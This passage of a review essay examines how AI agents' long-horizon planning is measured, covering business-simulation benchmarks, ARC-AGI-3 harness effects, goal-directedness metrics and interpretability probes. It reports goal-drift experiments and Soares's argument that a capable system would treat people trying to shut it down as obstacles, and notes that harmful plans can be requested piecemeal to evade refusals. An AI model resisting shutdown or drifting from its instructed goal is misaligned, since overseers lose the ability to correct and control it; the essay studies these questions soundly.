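Only the first three models finished any run with more money than they started with. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point in its best run and lost nearly all of it.

A short program with fixed rules beat every model. It kept its prices constant, sold to one group of customers and spent a set amount each day on advertising and development for that group. The comparison is unfair to the models, because the program used the best advertising channel, taken from the simulator's own settings, while the agents had to discover it from sales data. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu also tried 24 versions of the rules on the same seed and reported the best. Still, the result undercuts their statement that success requires continually revising the strategy, since an agent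 could have made $15 million in this market by choosing the right plan at the start and keeping to it.

The CEO-Bench paper argues that its benchmark is a harder test of long-term planning than Vending-Bench because investments pay back much later. In its best CEO-Bench run, Claude Fable 5 spent its balance down from $1 million to about $626,000 in the first 30 days and only later grew it to $12.6 million. Its balance in Vending-Bench 2 rose fairly steadily once it had found good suppliers and products. But the Vending-Bench 2 curve is an average of five runs, which smooths out ups and downs, while the CEO-Bench curve shows a single run chosen because it was the best.

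The behaviour of cautious models is better evidence that late returns make planning harder. Claude Opus 4.7 soon began cutting its spending and waiting, and its best run ended with about $71,000. Protecting cash is the same kind of mistake as the greedy choice in the two-step example, but it plays out over months. This makes the claim plausible, but to test it directly, an evaluator would have to vary only the delay in the simulator. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu varied the strength of the competitor, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better without one.

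They also shortened the run to 50 days, and no model finished above its starting balance. They conclude that most models are weak even at short-term goals, but this doesn't follow. When returns come late, the best 50-day plan may be to spend almost nothing, just as the shop owner who counts only the first 26 weeks does best by not opening.

The 500-day version also has an artificial end, so an investment that would pay back on day 520 is worthless, and letting the company decline can be the right strategy. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 of its best run, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers around the middle. Both count as successes because the score includes only cash, although a real owner would be left without a business.

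### Separating foresight from luck

GPT-5.6 Sol made over $11 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two, although all three used the same seed. If bankruptcy counts as zero, its average is $3.8 million. Ranking models by their best run rewards erratic results, and with only one seed, the ranking might differ in another market. YC-Bench uses three seeds and reports averages, but Claude Opus 4.6 made $750,000 on one seed and an average of about $1.5 million on the other two, so its $60,000 lead over GLM-5 means little. Cost is an obstacle to running more trials, since the best run of Claude Opus 4.8 in CEO-Bench cost $348 in computing fees.

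More runs would reduce the effect of luck, but a high balance can also come from a routine that suits the simulator. In YC-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash repeated four commands every turn and rarely inspected a task. It accepted 12 tasks from dishonest clients and failed all of them, yet still averaged $394,000, nearly four times as much as Sonnet 4.6 with its correct rules. The commands closely followed a routine in the test's instructions, so the people who wrote the test supplied much of the plan.

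Forecasts are more direct evidence of foresight. CEO-Bench has each agent forecast every week how much cash it will have four weeks later. In the first four weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20. Fable 5 was investing heavily at the time, which made its balance harder to forecast than if it had spent nothing. Near the end of its best run, it also wrote a program that projected its cash for the remaining weeks under several assumptions about how many customers would cancel. This fits well with Nau's description of planning as prediction plus search. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu also measure foresight by how often an agent's notes contain the word "if", but this may reflect writing style as much as planning.

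A language model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench, and Chen, Narasimhan and Liu warn that such a supplier may reward promises no real business would believe. Their own simulator avoids this by using formulas for nearly everything, including customers' decisions. But it reduces the product to a quality score, so an agent can never come up with a good idea for a new product, and it leaves out fundraising, security and legal compliance. Success in this simulator may therefore not carry over to a real company.

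### Games without instructions

Unlike the simulated businesses, which come with a stated goal and a list of possible actions, ARC-AGI-3 gives the player neither a goal nor an explanation of the controls. Each game has several levels on a two-dimensional grid, and a model receives every new position as text. It has to try actions, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win. In the formal account's notation, it must learn both γ and G by playing.

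The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had about 500 members of the public play, and its baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. The score therefore penalises extensive trial and error, but it does not distinguish actions that gather information from failed attempts at the goal.

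ARC Prize states that humans can solve all of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person solves every one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the people tested scored an average of 48% on the public games.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in the summer of 2026. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) announced a record of 30.16%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing context. With the second harness, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

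Astra kept track of the games in a shorthand it invented. In one game, a line of its notes lists how far to extend or retract each coloured mechanism, and in what order. ARC Prize also tested it in a third harness, where it could write and run programs. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find paths, then added rules for combat and patrol movements. Another program checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

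ARC Prize found that once the leading models understand how a game works, they usually carry out the solution about as efficiently as people do. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even in the games they solved. The main difficulty therefore seems to be discovering the rules, and the planning that follows may be fairly easy. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so they don't test how well a system handles uncertain results or opponents with plans of their own.

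Practice could explain part of the rise. Astra's scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish, so a developer would find it hard to train on their solutions. But a developer could train a model on the 25 public games, or on thousands of imitations, to teach it general habits for exploring such games. The model would gain a real ability, but its scores would be weaker evidence that it can cope with an unfamiliar world. One entrant in the ARC-AGI-3 competition reports in ARC Prize (2026), an announcement of prizes, that tests on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores. Developers could also train for the business tests, since He and colleagues published their simulator, and Chen, Narasimhan and Liu released records of every run.

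### How much of the ability lies in the harness?

Astra's two scores come from the same model, so the difference must come from the harness. OpenAI had examined the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest moves when the history grew too long. The model had only earlier moves and brief notes to go on, so it had to work out much of the game again on every turn. OpenAI changed two settings so that the harness kept the reasoning and replaced the oldest part of the history with a summary. The table shows both models at their highest reasoning setting.

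| Model and games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept and history summarized |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unpublished games | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Sol's official score on the standard harness was 7.8%. Replacing Sol with Astra adds 55 points, and then changing the harness adds another 36. In the opposite order, changing the harness adds 25 points to Sol's score on the public games, and then switching to Astra adds about 60. These figures are rough because the two sets of games differ, but the model contributes more in either order. The size of each contribution depends on which change comes first, because better memory helps a model more when it has more useful information to remember.

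News coverage often missed this distinction. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the most widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, was between models using different harnesses. It also stresses that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning setting at "none", well above its best score in the standard harness. That setting should leave little private reasoning to keep, so much of the benefit probably came from better handling of the visible history.

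Which score to use depends on the question. ARC Prize responded to OpenAI by defending its standard harness as a fair way to compare models from different companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It now reports both scores. But losing its reasoning after every move handicaps a model, so the higher score is the better estimate of what Astra can do.

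However, a company's own harness is not always better. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu ran most of CEO-Bench in a minimal harness, which clears the history each simulated week and keeps only the instructions and a notes file. When they ran Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's, Codex, both models took far fewer turns per simulated day and made less money than in the minimal harness. They suspect that the tools' built-in instructions, which are written for software engineering, are responsible. If so, the models made less money because they did less work on the task, not because they were less able to plan.

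A single setting can also have opposite effects on different models. When He and colleagues gave agents in YC-Bench the last 30 turns of history instead of 20, GPT-5.4 Mini's average funds rose by 123%, but GPT-5.4 completed fewer than half as many tasks. Each model they tried had a best history length, beyond which it did worse. These averages come from only three seeds, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

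In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu write that the harness, rather than the model, often limits the length of task an agent can complete. They also list the division between model and harness as one of the field's most important unsolved measurement problems. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support their claim about the harness, but the business tests support it less well, because models in identical harnesses achieved very different results. Every agent in YC-Bench had the same notes file, but Grok 4.20 did not act on a warning it had saved there. After writing that it had one month of money left, it accepted a task from a client for whom it had never completed one.

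A developer could write a harness that refuses tasks from such clients. The agent would then earn more, but the planning would come from the developer. CEO-Bench's fixed rules are the extreme case, since they use no model and still beat every model. Success is evidence about the model if the harness only stores and returns the model's own thoughts, but part of the credit belongs to the developer if the harness contains knowledge of the task.

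OpenAI's harness for ARC-AGI-3 appears to be of the first kind, since it retains reasoning and summarizes history the same way for any task. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* later reported that Claude Opus 5, which had officially scored 30.16%, completed every level in the company's own harness. This result is harder to judge because, although the harness is a general-purpose product, the company was testing its own software, and success on public games would be weaker evidence than success on unpublished ones.

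To measure how much the model and the harness each contribute, evaluators would have to run several models in several harnesses on the same unpublished tasks, many times each. ARC Prize's double scores are a start. No one has yet done the same for simulated businesses, so a result such as Fable 5's $12.6 million shows only what one model achieved in one harness, on the best of three attempts.

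## Tests of whether a model uses its abilities towards a goal

In YC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a sound rule for accepting tasks and broke it on the next turn. It may have been unable to apply the rule while also reading offers and assigning staff, or it may have been able to but didn't. The final balance doesn't show which. If the model left an ability unused, its score understates what it might do with a better prompt or more training.

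One way to tell inability from lack of effort is to test the ability by itself. If an agent reliably checks workloads against deadlines when that is its only task, but skips the check when it runs a company, it had the ability and did not use it. Another way is to encourage the agent, since encouragement should improve effort more than ability. Neither test is conclusive, because doing two things at once may be a separate ability that the agent lacks.

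### Comparing an agent with its own best

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measure goal-directedness in three steps. They test an agent on each ability that a task requires, predict the score it would get if it used those abilities fully, and compare the prediction with its actual score.

The tasks take place in a version of Blocksworld in which each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall. In some tasks the agent has to measure the blocks itself, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The agent is told that readings are noisy and that it can take several.

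In the simplest task, the agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In a separate test, it only has to estimate the height of one block, and Everitt and colleagues record its errors. They then simulate the tower task 10,000 times. Each time, they add errors drawn from this record to the true heights, pick the two blocks that now seem tallest, and note how tall those two really are together. The average is the score the agent should reach if it measures as carefully in the tower task as it did in the separate test. Goal-directedness is then

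GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_full − R_random),

where R_actual is the agent's average score, R_random is the average score of random choices, and R_full is the predicted score with full use of its abilities. A value of 1 means that the agent did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 that it did no better than chance. A value above 1 would mean that the evaluators had underestimated its abilities.

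An imaginary agent builds a tower from two of five blocks. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. Given its measuring errors, the agent could average 17.0 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm, so GD = (16.2 − 15) / (17.0 − 15) = 0.6. If its towers averaged 17.0 cm, it would score 1 despite falling short of 17.5 cm, because 17.0 cm is the best it could do with its imperfect measurements.

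Everitt and colleagues used four tasks.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | measure blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | given the heights, state how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height | thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | build the two towers as well, although 20% of actions go wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes appears | the same three, and building a given arrangement |
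| Combined | do all of this without knowing the heights | all five |

The tests were run in March and April 2025 on eight models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Reasoning models were also tested, but they often invented the environment's replies.

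Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, even though no task involved more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring, but the gap was too small to be certain. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, remarked that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without doing so. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, which is taller than any block can be, and it built a poor pair of towers.

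Models' goal-directedness scores did not always match their performance. No model did the full Plan and Execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet built their towers about as well in it as in the separate building test, so they scored very high on goal-directedness. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly in the separate test but did no better than the other models on the full task, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

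The models ranked similarly across the four tasks. Their ranking also broadly matched two simpler signs of persistence: how often a model rebuilt a 15-block tower that kept collapsing, and how many measurements it took when it could stop at any time. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers modestly, but they stayed well below the height its abilities predicted. Telling it that the answer didn't matter made its towers worse.

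The measure assumes that models try harder on short tests than on long tasks. If a model is also careless in the short tests, the prediction is too low and its goal-directedness looks too high. The measure can also make goal-directedness look too low, which is a more serious problem for studying long-term planning. It counts any drop in performance when a model combines its abilities as a lack of goal-directedness, but keeping track of several subtasks is arguably part of planning. Everitt and colleagues answer that the models' written reasoning nearly always showed the right approach, and that the length of the context did not explain the drop. The models therefore probably understood the task, but a model can understand an approach and still be unable to follow it. Some of the carelessness may also come from training, since developers may have taught these models to keep their answers short.

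The eight models are now old, and the tasks are tiny. A similar test using the simulated businesses would be more informative. It would separately measure how well an agent inspects tasks, forecasts cash and recognises dishonest clients, then use those results to predict its final balance. The prediction would be much harder because mistakes in a business affect one another, whereas the height of one block doesn't depend on another's.

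### Does a goal predict the behaviour?

Two earlier papers use "goal-directedness" differently, to mean how well a goal explains what an agent does. Both draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, express this as a number. For a single decision with n options, they suppose that the agent chooses option a with a probability proportional to e^(β·U(a)), where U(a) is how well the option serves the goal and β is the agent's competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the agent chooses the best option more and more reliably. They pick the β that best predicts the observed behaviour and calculate how much better it predicts than a random guess:

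MEG = E[ln p_β(a)] − ln(1/n).

In the paper's example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. Reaching the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best fit is β = ln 2, which predicts exactly 80%. The first term is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and a random guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour equally well.

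Suppose the first mouse has a poor sense of smell and can't do better than 80%. MacDermott and colleagues' measure still gives it 0.19, whereas Everitt and colleagues' would give it a perfect 1. The older measure therefore mixes ability with effort, and Everitt and colleagues give this as their reason for replacing it. Tom Everitt is an author of both papers.

It has a different advantage. Evaluators don't need to know the goal in advance, because they can search over many possible goals for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if today's actions can influence next week only through tomorrow's situation, an agent that is goal-directed towards next week must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's situation. Evaluators could therefore find signs of a long-term goal without waiting for its outcome. But behaviour that aims at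 tomorrow's situation may have no purpose beyond it.

The score also depends heavily on which outcomes evaluators consider. If they leave out the outcome an agent really aims for, the score may be misleadingly low. Counting the agent's own actions as an outcome makes the score uninformative, because any deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed towards the actions it produces. MacDermott and colleagues computed the measure only for small simulated worlds, and warn that it may be impractical for larger ones.

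In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) ask whether a policy, a rule for what to do in each state, looks like one that somebody chose for the sake of some reward. They compare two ways of generating policies. One picks actions at random, and the other picks random rewards and then finds a near-optimal policy for them. The goal-directedness of a policy π is the ratio of its probabilities under the two:

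G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random actions).

In a hypothetical world of two rooms, A and B, an agent can stay or move at each step and earns a reward for the room it ends up in. There are four policies.

| Policy | Probability with random actions | Probability with random rewards | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A and stay there | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| Go to B and stay there | 25% | 50% | 2 |
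| Stay in either room | 25% | 0% | 0 |
| Always change rooms | 25% | 0% | 0 |

One room almost always has the higher reward, and the best policy is to go there and stay. The other two policies are never optimal, so following either one is not evidence of a goal.

Larger worlds have too many policies to list, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which method produced a policy. If the training data has equal numbers of policies from each method, and the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from random rewards, then G = p/(1 − p). For "go to A and stay there", p is two thirds, so G is again 2.

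One way to detect foresight is to use sparse rewards, which are zero or nearly zero in most places. An agent in a long corridor with a single reward at the far end has to take many steps without reward, so a policy that succeeds there is more likely to be far-sighted than one that collects something at each step. Of all the measures here, this one comes closest to measuring how far ahead an agent looks.

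Their evidence from language models is weak, however. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B on maths problems, using the training signal from every token, ten random tokens or one random token. A classifier could tell the copies apart by their internal activity, even on a different set of problems. But predicting one random token doesn't require a model to look ahead the way walking down the corridor does, so the classifier may have learned to recognise a training method that has little to do with goals.

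An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal would score low on Everitt and colleagues' measure, which covers only the goal in the instructions, but could score high on Xu and Rivera's. It could also score high on MacDermott and colleagues' measure if they searched over possible goals.

### What happens inside the model

An agent may also act sensibly on a mistaken picture of its surroundings. Someone who watches only its moves can't distinguish this from aimlessness. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combined a behavioural test with an examination of the model's internal activity. It studied one model, GPT-OSS-20B, which had to navigate mazes on square grids 7 to 15 cells wide. The model saw the whole maze as text and chose one step at a time.

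The model made more wrong moves in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Arghal and colleagues then changed the mazes without changing their difficulty, by reflecting, rotating or transposing them or by swapping the start and goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, so the model was not relying on a preference for some direction or corner.

Arghal and colleagues also added keys to the mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a maze with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key that lay on one of them in 67% of runs. They suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. The useless key had little effect on success, which was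 98.9% in the maze without a door. In the two-route maze, success was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without it, but with only about a hundred pairs of runs, this difference could be due to chance.

To test whether the model represented the maze internally, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's activations as input. For a given position on the grid, a probe predicted whether it held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Before the model began its written reasoning, the better type of probe was right about 75% of the time. Its predicted positions for the agent and the goal were less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids, but it often missed walls. After the reasoning, its accuracy fell to 60%.

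Arghal and colleagues used these decoded maps to re-examine the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the decoded one. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but some of the wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by chance, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is good.

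A second kind of probe tried to read the model's next ten moves all at once.

| Moves predicted correctly from the start | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| First five moves | 7.3% | lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |
| First seven moves | 3.8% | lower than before reasoning | 0.006% |

The activations therefore contain some information about moves several steps ahead. After the model reasons, they contain more information about the next move and less about distant ones. The plan may still exist, since the model can look back at the reasoning it has just written. Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat. In an open maze, a probe could predict several moves from the rough direction of the goal alone, without detecting any plan.

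Another weakness is that a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Arghal and colleagues could change the model's moves by altering its activations only when they altered all layers at once.

Researchers at Anthropic had more success with interventions when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the model often activates candidate rhyme words before it starts the second line. After a first line ending in "grab it", for instance, the model's representation of "rabbit" was already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The chosen word shaped the words leading up to it, so this is good evidence that a language model can look ahead even though it produces text one token at a time.

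This result shows little about planning over long horizons. The plan covers one line of verse, perhaps eight words, and nothing happens between choosing the rhyme and using it that could force the model to revise the plan. The model has also read a great many couplets. The shop owner's plan has to survive a refused permit and months of waiting. An agent with such a plan would probably keep most of it in written notes, which researchers can read without a probe.

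### Soares's argument about wanting

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, believes that long-term ability and goal-directed behaviour can't be separated for long. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023), he responded to people who were reassured that language models did not seem to want anything. He pointed out that these models were also bad at long tasks, and argued that the two observations were more or less the same fact.

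Soares uses "wanting" to mean only a pattern of behaviour. A system wants an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, however it works internally. A chess program that wins however its opponent plays behaves as if it wanted checkmate. Long real-world tasks are full of surprises, and a system that switched to a new target after each surprise would rarely finish one. A system that does finish them must keep returning to its target, so it wants the outcome in Soares's sense.

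Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that a system may pursue a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. Evolution selected humans for having many descendants, but it did so by giving them desires for food, warmth and admiration that usually led to descendants. After people invented birth control, satisfying those desires no longer led to descendants as reliably. Soares expects an AI system to similarly acquire a complicated mix of goals that merely correlated with success in training. A very capable system of this kind would treat people who tried to shut it down as obstacles to those goals.

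The first claim is close to true by definition, as Soares says. It's still useful, because developers who make agents better at long tasks also make them more persistent, even if they don't think of it that way. But the persistence a task requires depends on how many surprises it contains. The fixed rules that beat every model in CEO-Bench never returned to a target, because they never responded to anything. So completing a long task in a predictable world isn't evidence that a system wants anything.

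Success may also depend on people or software around the model. If a harness repeats the goal on every turn, or a manager corrects the agent each morning, the whole system keeps pursuing the goal, but the model might not do so alone.

A critical review published beneath the essay accepts Soares's first claim, which links long-term ability to wanting, but disputes his conclusion about shutdown and denies that disaster follows. The reviewer points out that an AI system could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and that integrity could prevail when the two conflict, as it does in many people. Developers might also build the desire to finish the task so that it does not extend to resisting them, or they could keep humans in the loop and avoid building systems that pursue long-term goals alone. The reviewer grants that each of these approaches faces difficulties.

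### Agents that drift from their goals

Experiments on goal drift test whether agents keep to a goal in the way Soares describes. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent to pursue a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The fund then received emails and news articles that favoured another goal, such as profit, but never told the agent to change its goal.

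Arike and colleagues measured drift as the fall in the share of its budget that an agent put into suitable stocks. If an agent invests 80% of its budget in low-emission companies when left alone and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.2. A second score counts unsuitable stocks that the agent should have sold but kept.

The tests covered GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all models from 2024. When the instructions simply stated the goal, every agent drifted from it under pressure. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. There was almost no drift when the instructions stressed that the stated goal was the agent's "one and only goal".

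The plain instructions make these scores hard to interpret. A human fund manager might reasonably take investors' complaints into account, so some of the measured drift may be the model's judgment of what its employer now wants. Arike and colleagues found that messages worked best when they appealed to a model's training to be helpful, for example by describing the needs of pension funds.

In a harder test that avoids much of this ambiguity, the agents had to maximize profit for a while to help them reduce emissions later, then switch back to that goal. Most of them drifted more the longer the first phase lasted, despite the emphatic instructions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought enough low-emission stocks in all 240 runs, even when the first phase lasted 64 quarters and filled more than 90,000 tokens. At worst, it was slightly slow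 to sell its old holdings. In general, agents were worse at selling stocks that didn't fit the goal than at buying ones that did.

The length of the history did not seem to be the main cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single repeated token of the same total length, most agents drifted much less. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, agents drifted more as the number of random replies increased. They infer that an agent tends to continue whatever pattern its history contains, much as models in the running-sum test repeated their own mistakes. But most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

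These results refute the idea that a system will keep a goal just because someone stated it clearly at the start. They fit Soares's prediction, since the agents that drifted also failed at the long task and the one that kept its goal succeeded. Only an agent that reliably succeeded at long and surprising tasks without returning to a target would contradict him. We also can't learn much about current models from this test, since it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Arike and colleagues advise against using it to compare newer ones.

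### Incoherence on longer tasks

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines whether a model that fails does so consistently, as if pursuing the wrong goal, or differently each time. The difference matters because an AI system that makes random mistakes may cause accidents but is unlikely to carry out a long plan against people's wishes.

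One test is to run a model many times on the same task and split its average error into two parts, error = bias² + variance. Bias is how far the model's average result lies from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from run to run. Incoherence is the variance divided by the average error.

| Orders in repeated runs | Average | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
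| always 110 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 or 120, equally often | 110 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |

The first agent behaves as if its target were 110. The second has no consistent error at all.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and models from the Qwen3 family on questions about science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Models often reason for longer on harder questions, so they also compared runs of the same question. Runs longer than the median were more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate. This doesn't prove that length causes incoherence, because a model that happens to be unsure may both reason for longer and give more varied answers.

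Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were about equally incoherent or more so. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks apparently learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

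Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected. An agent acting in the world can rarely do this, because actions such as signing a lease can't be repeated and averaged. Giving models a larger budget for reasoning also made most of them slightly more coherent. This is compatible with the main finding, because a larger budget can help a model correct itself even if its unusually long attempts are the erratic ones.

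Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, and it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose bias² falls from 80 to 10 and variance from 20 to 10. The total error drops from 100 to 20, yet incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The improved model hits its target far more reliably, so it wants the target more in Soares's sense of the word. His claim is about how systems succeed at long tasks, which incoherence doesn't measure because it describes only their failures.

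The tests also gave the models little chance to show a wrong goal. A multiple-choice question has one right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks rewarded what people wanted. They worry that bias would dominate if developers trained a capable model on a badly specified objective. Soares's second claim is about a related danger, that a system learns goals that only accompanied success in training. Still, the results are evidence against the view that today's models fail mainly by pursuing hidden goals on ordinary tasks, and they show that greater size alone does not make a model's errors consistent.

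The useless keys come closer to a test of the second claim. In many games, picking up a key usually accompanies progress, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to go for keys even where they did nothing. This is a small example of the tangle of goals Soares expects. But the model still reached the exit in nearly every maze with a useless key and no door, so the key influenced its behavior much less than the goal in its instructions did. A fuller test would use long tasks on which agents usually succeed, change the surroundings so that the stated goal and the things that usually accompany it require different actions, and observe which of them the agent returns to after each setback.

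## How general planning ability relates to narrow dangerous capabilities

Soares's argument is about any system that can finish long and surprising tasks, whatever the tasks are for. Most safety tests measure narrower abilities, such as helping with a weapon or breaking into a network. Planning fits poorly into such tests because it is useful for nearly everything, and researchers disagree about whether to measure it at all.

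### Why planning has no threat scenario of its own

CSIS counts a skill as a dangerous capability if it substantially weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm. To apply this test, an evaluator has to name an actor, a harmful outcome and the obstacle between them, such as an amateur who lacks the expertise to make a chemical weapon. Planning ability could weaken obstacles to almost any goal, including a successful vaccination campaign, so a planning score doesn't show which harm has become easier to cause.

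CSIS compares the path to harm to a ladder that has to reach a gate. The actor's money, materials, staff and knowledge are rungs already in place, and an AI model adds others, which can include plans. A criminal organisation with experienced organisers gains little from a model that plans well, while a chemist who has never organised anything may gain a lot. Neither gets far if other rungs are missing, such as the centrifuges needed to enrich uranium, which a model can't supply even though it can explain the process.

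Planning also multiplies the value of other skills. If a harmful project succeeds only when both the technical work and the plan succeed, and the two are independent, its probability of success is the product of their probabilities.

| Chance that the technical work succeeds | Project succeeds with a 10% chance that the plan holds | Project succeeds with a 90% chance that the plan holds |
|---|---|---|
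| 10% | 1% | 9% |
| 90% | 9% | 81% |

Better planning adds 8 percentage points if technical skill is weak and 72 if it is strong. The gain from better technical skill depends on planning in the same way, so testing either one alone can miss most of the danger. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest cases to combine several dangerous capabilities. They add that a user, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a capability the model lacks. A model that knows a lot of chemistry but plans badly is therefore still unsafe when used by someone who plans well.

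Two biology studies that CSIS describes illustrate the difference between writing a plan and carrying it out. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% had succeeded with the internet alone, for example, about 54% would have succeeded with the model. In the other, 153 people did multistage laboratory work, and access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed it. The studies set different tasks, and the second did not test whether a model can carry out its own plan, because people did the laboratory work. Access may also have had an effect too small for the trial to detect. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to treat a well-written plan as proof that the person or model that wrote it could carry it out.

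Developers also can't withhold planning as they can withhold some kinds of knowledge. A company can train its model to refuse questions about nerve agents and lose few customers, but a model trained to refuse to plan would be useless to the shop owner too. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the EU's AI Act, encourages methods that reduce a danger while keeping the related benefits. Its example is reducing biosecurity risks without unduly weakening biomedical abilities, though it acknowledges that this precision takes more effort. It is hard to see how to do the same for planning, because budgeting, putting tasks in order and preparing for setbacks are much the same in lawful and unlawful projects. A model can refuse to help with a harmful goal when a user states it, but the user can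 avoid stating it by asking for one innocent-looking part of the plan at a time.

### Where risk documents put planning

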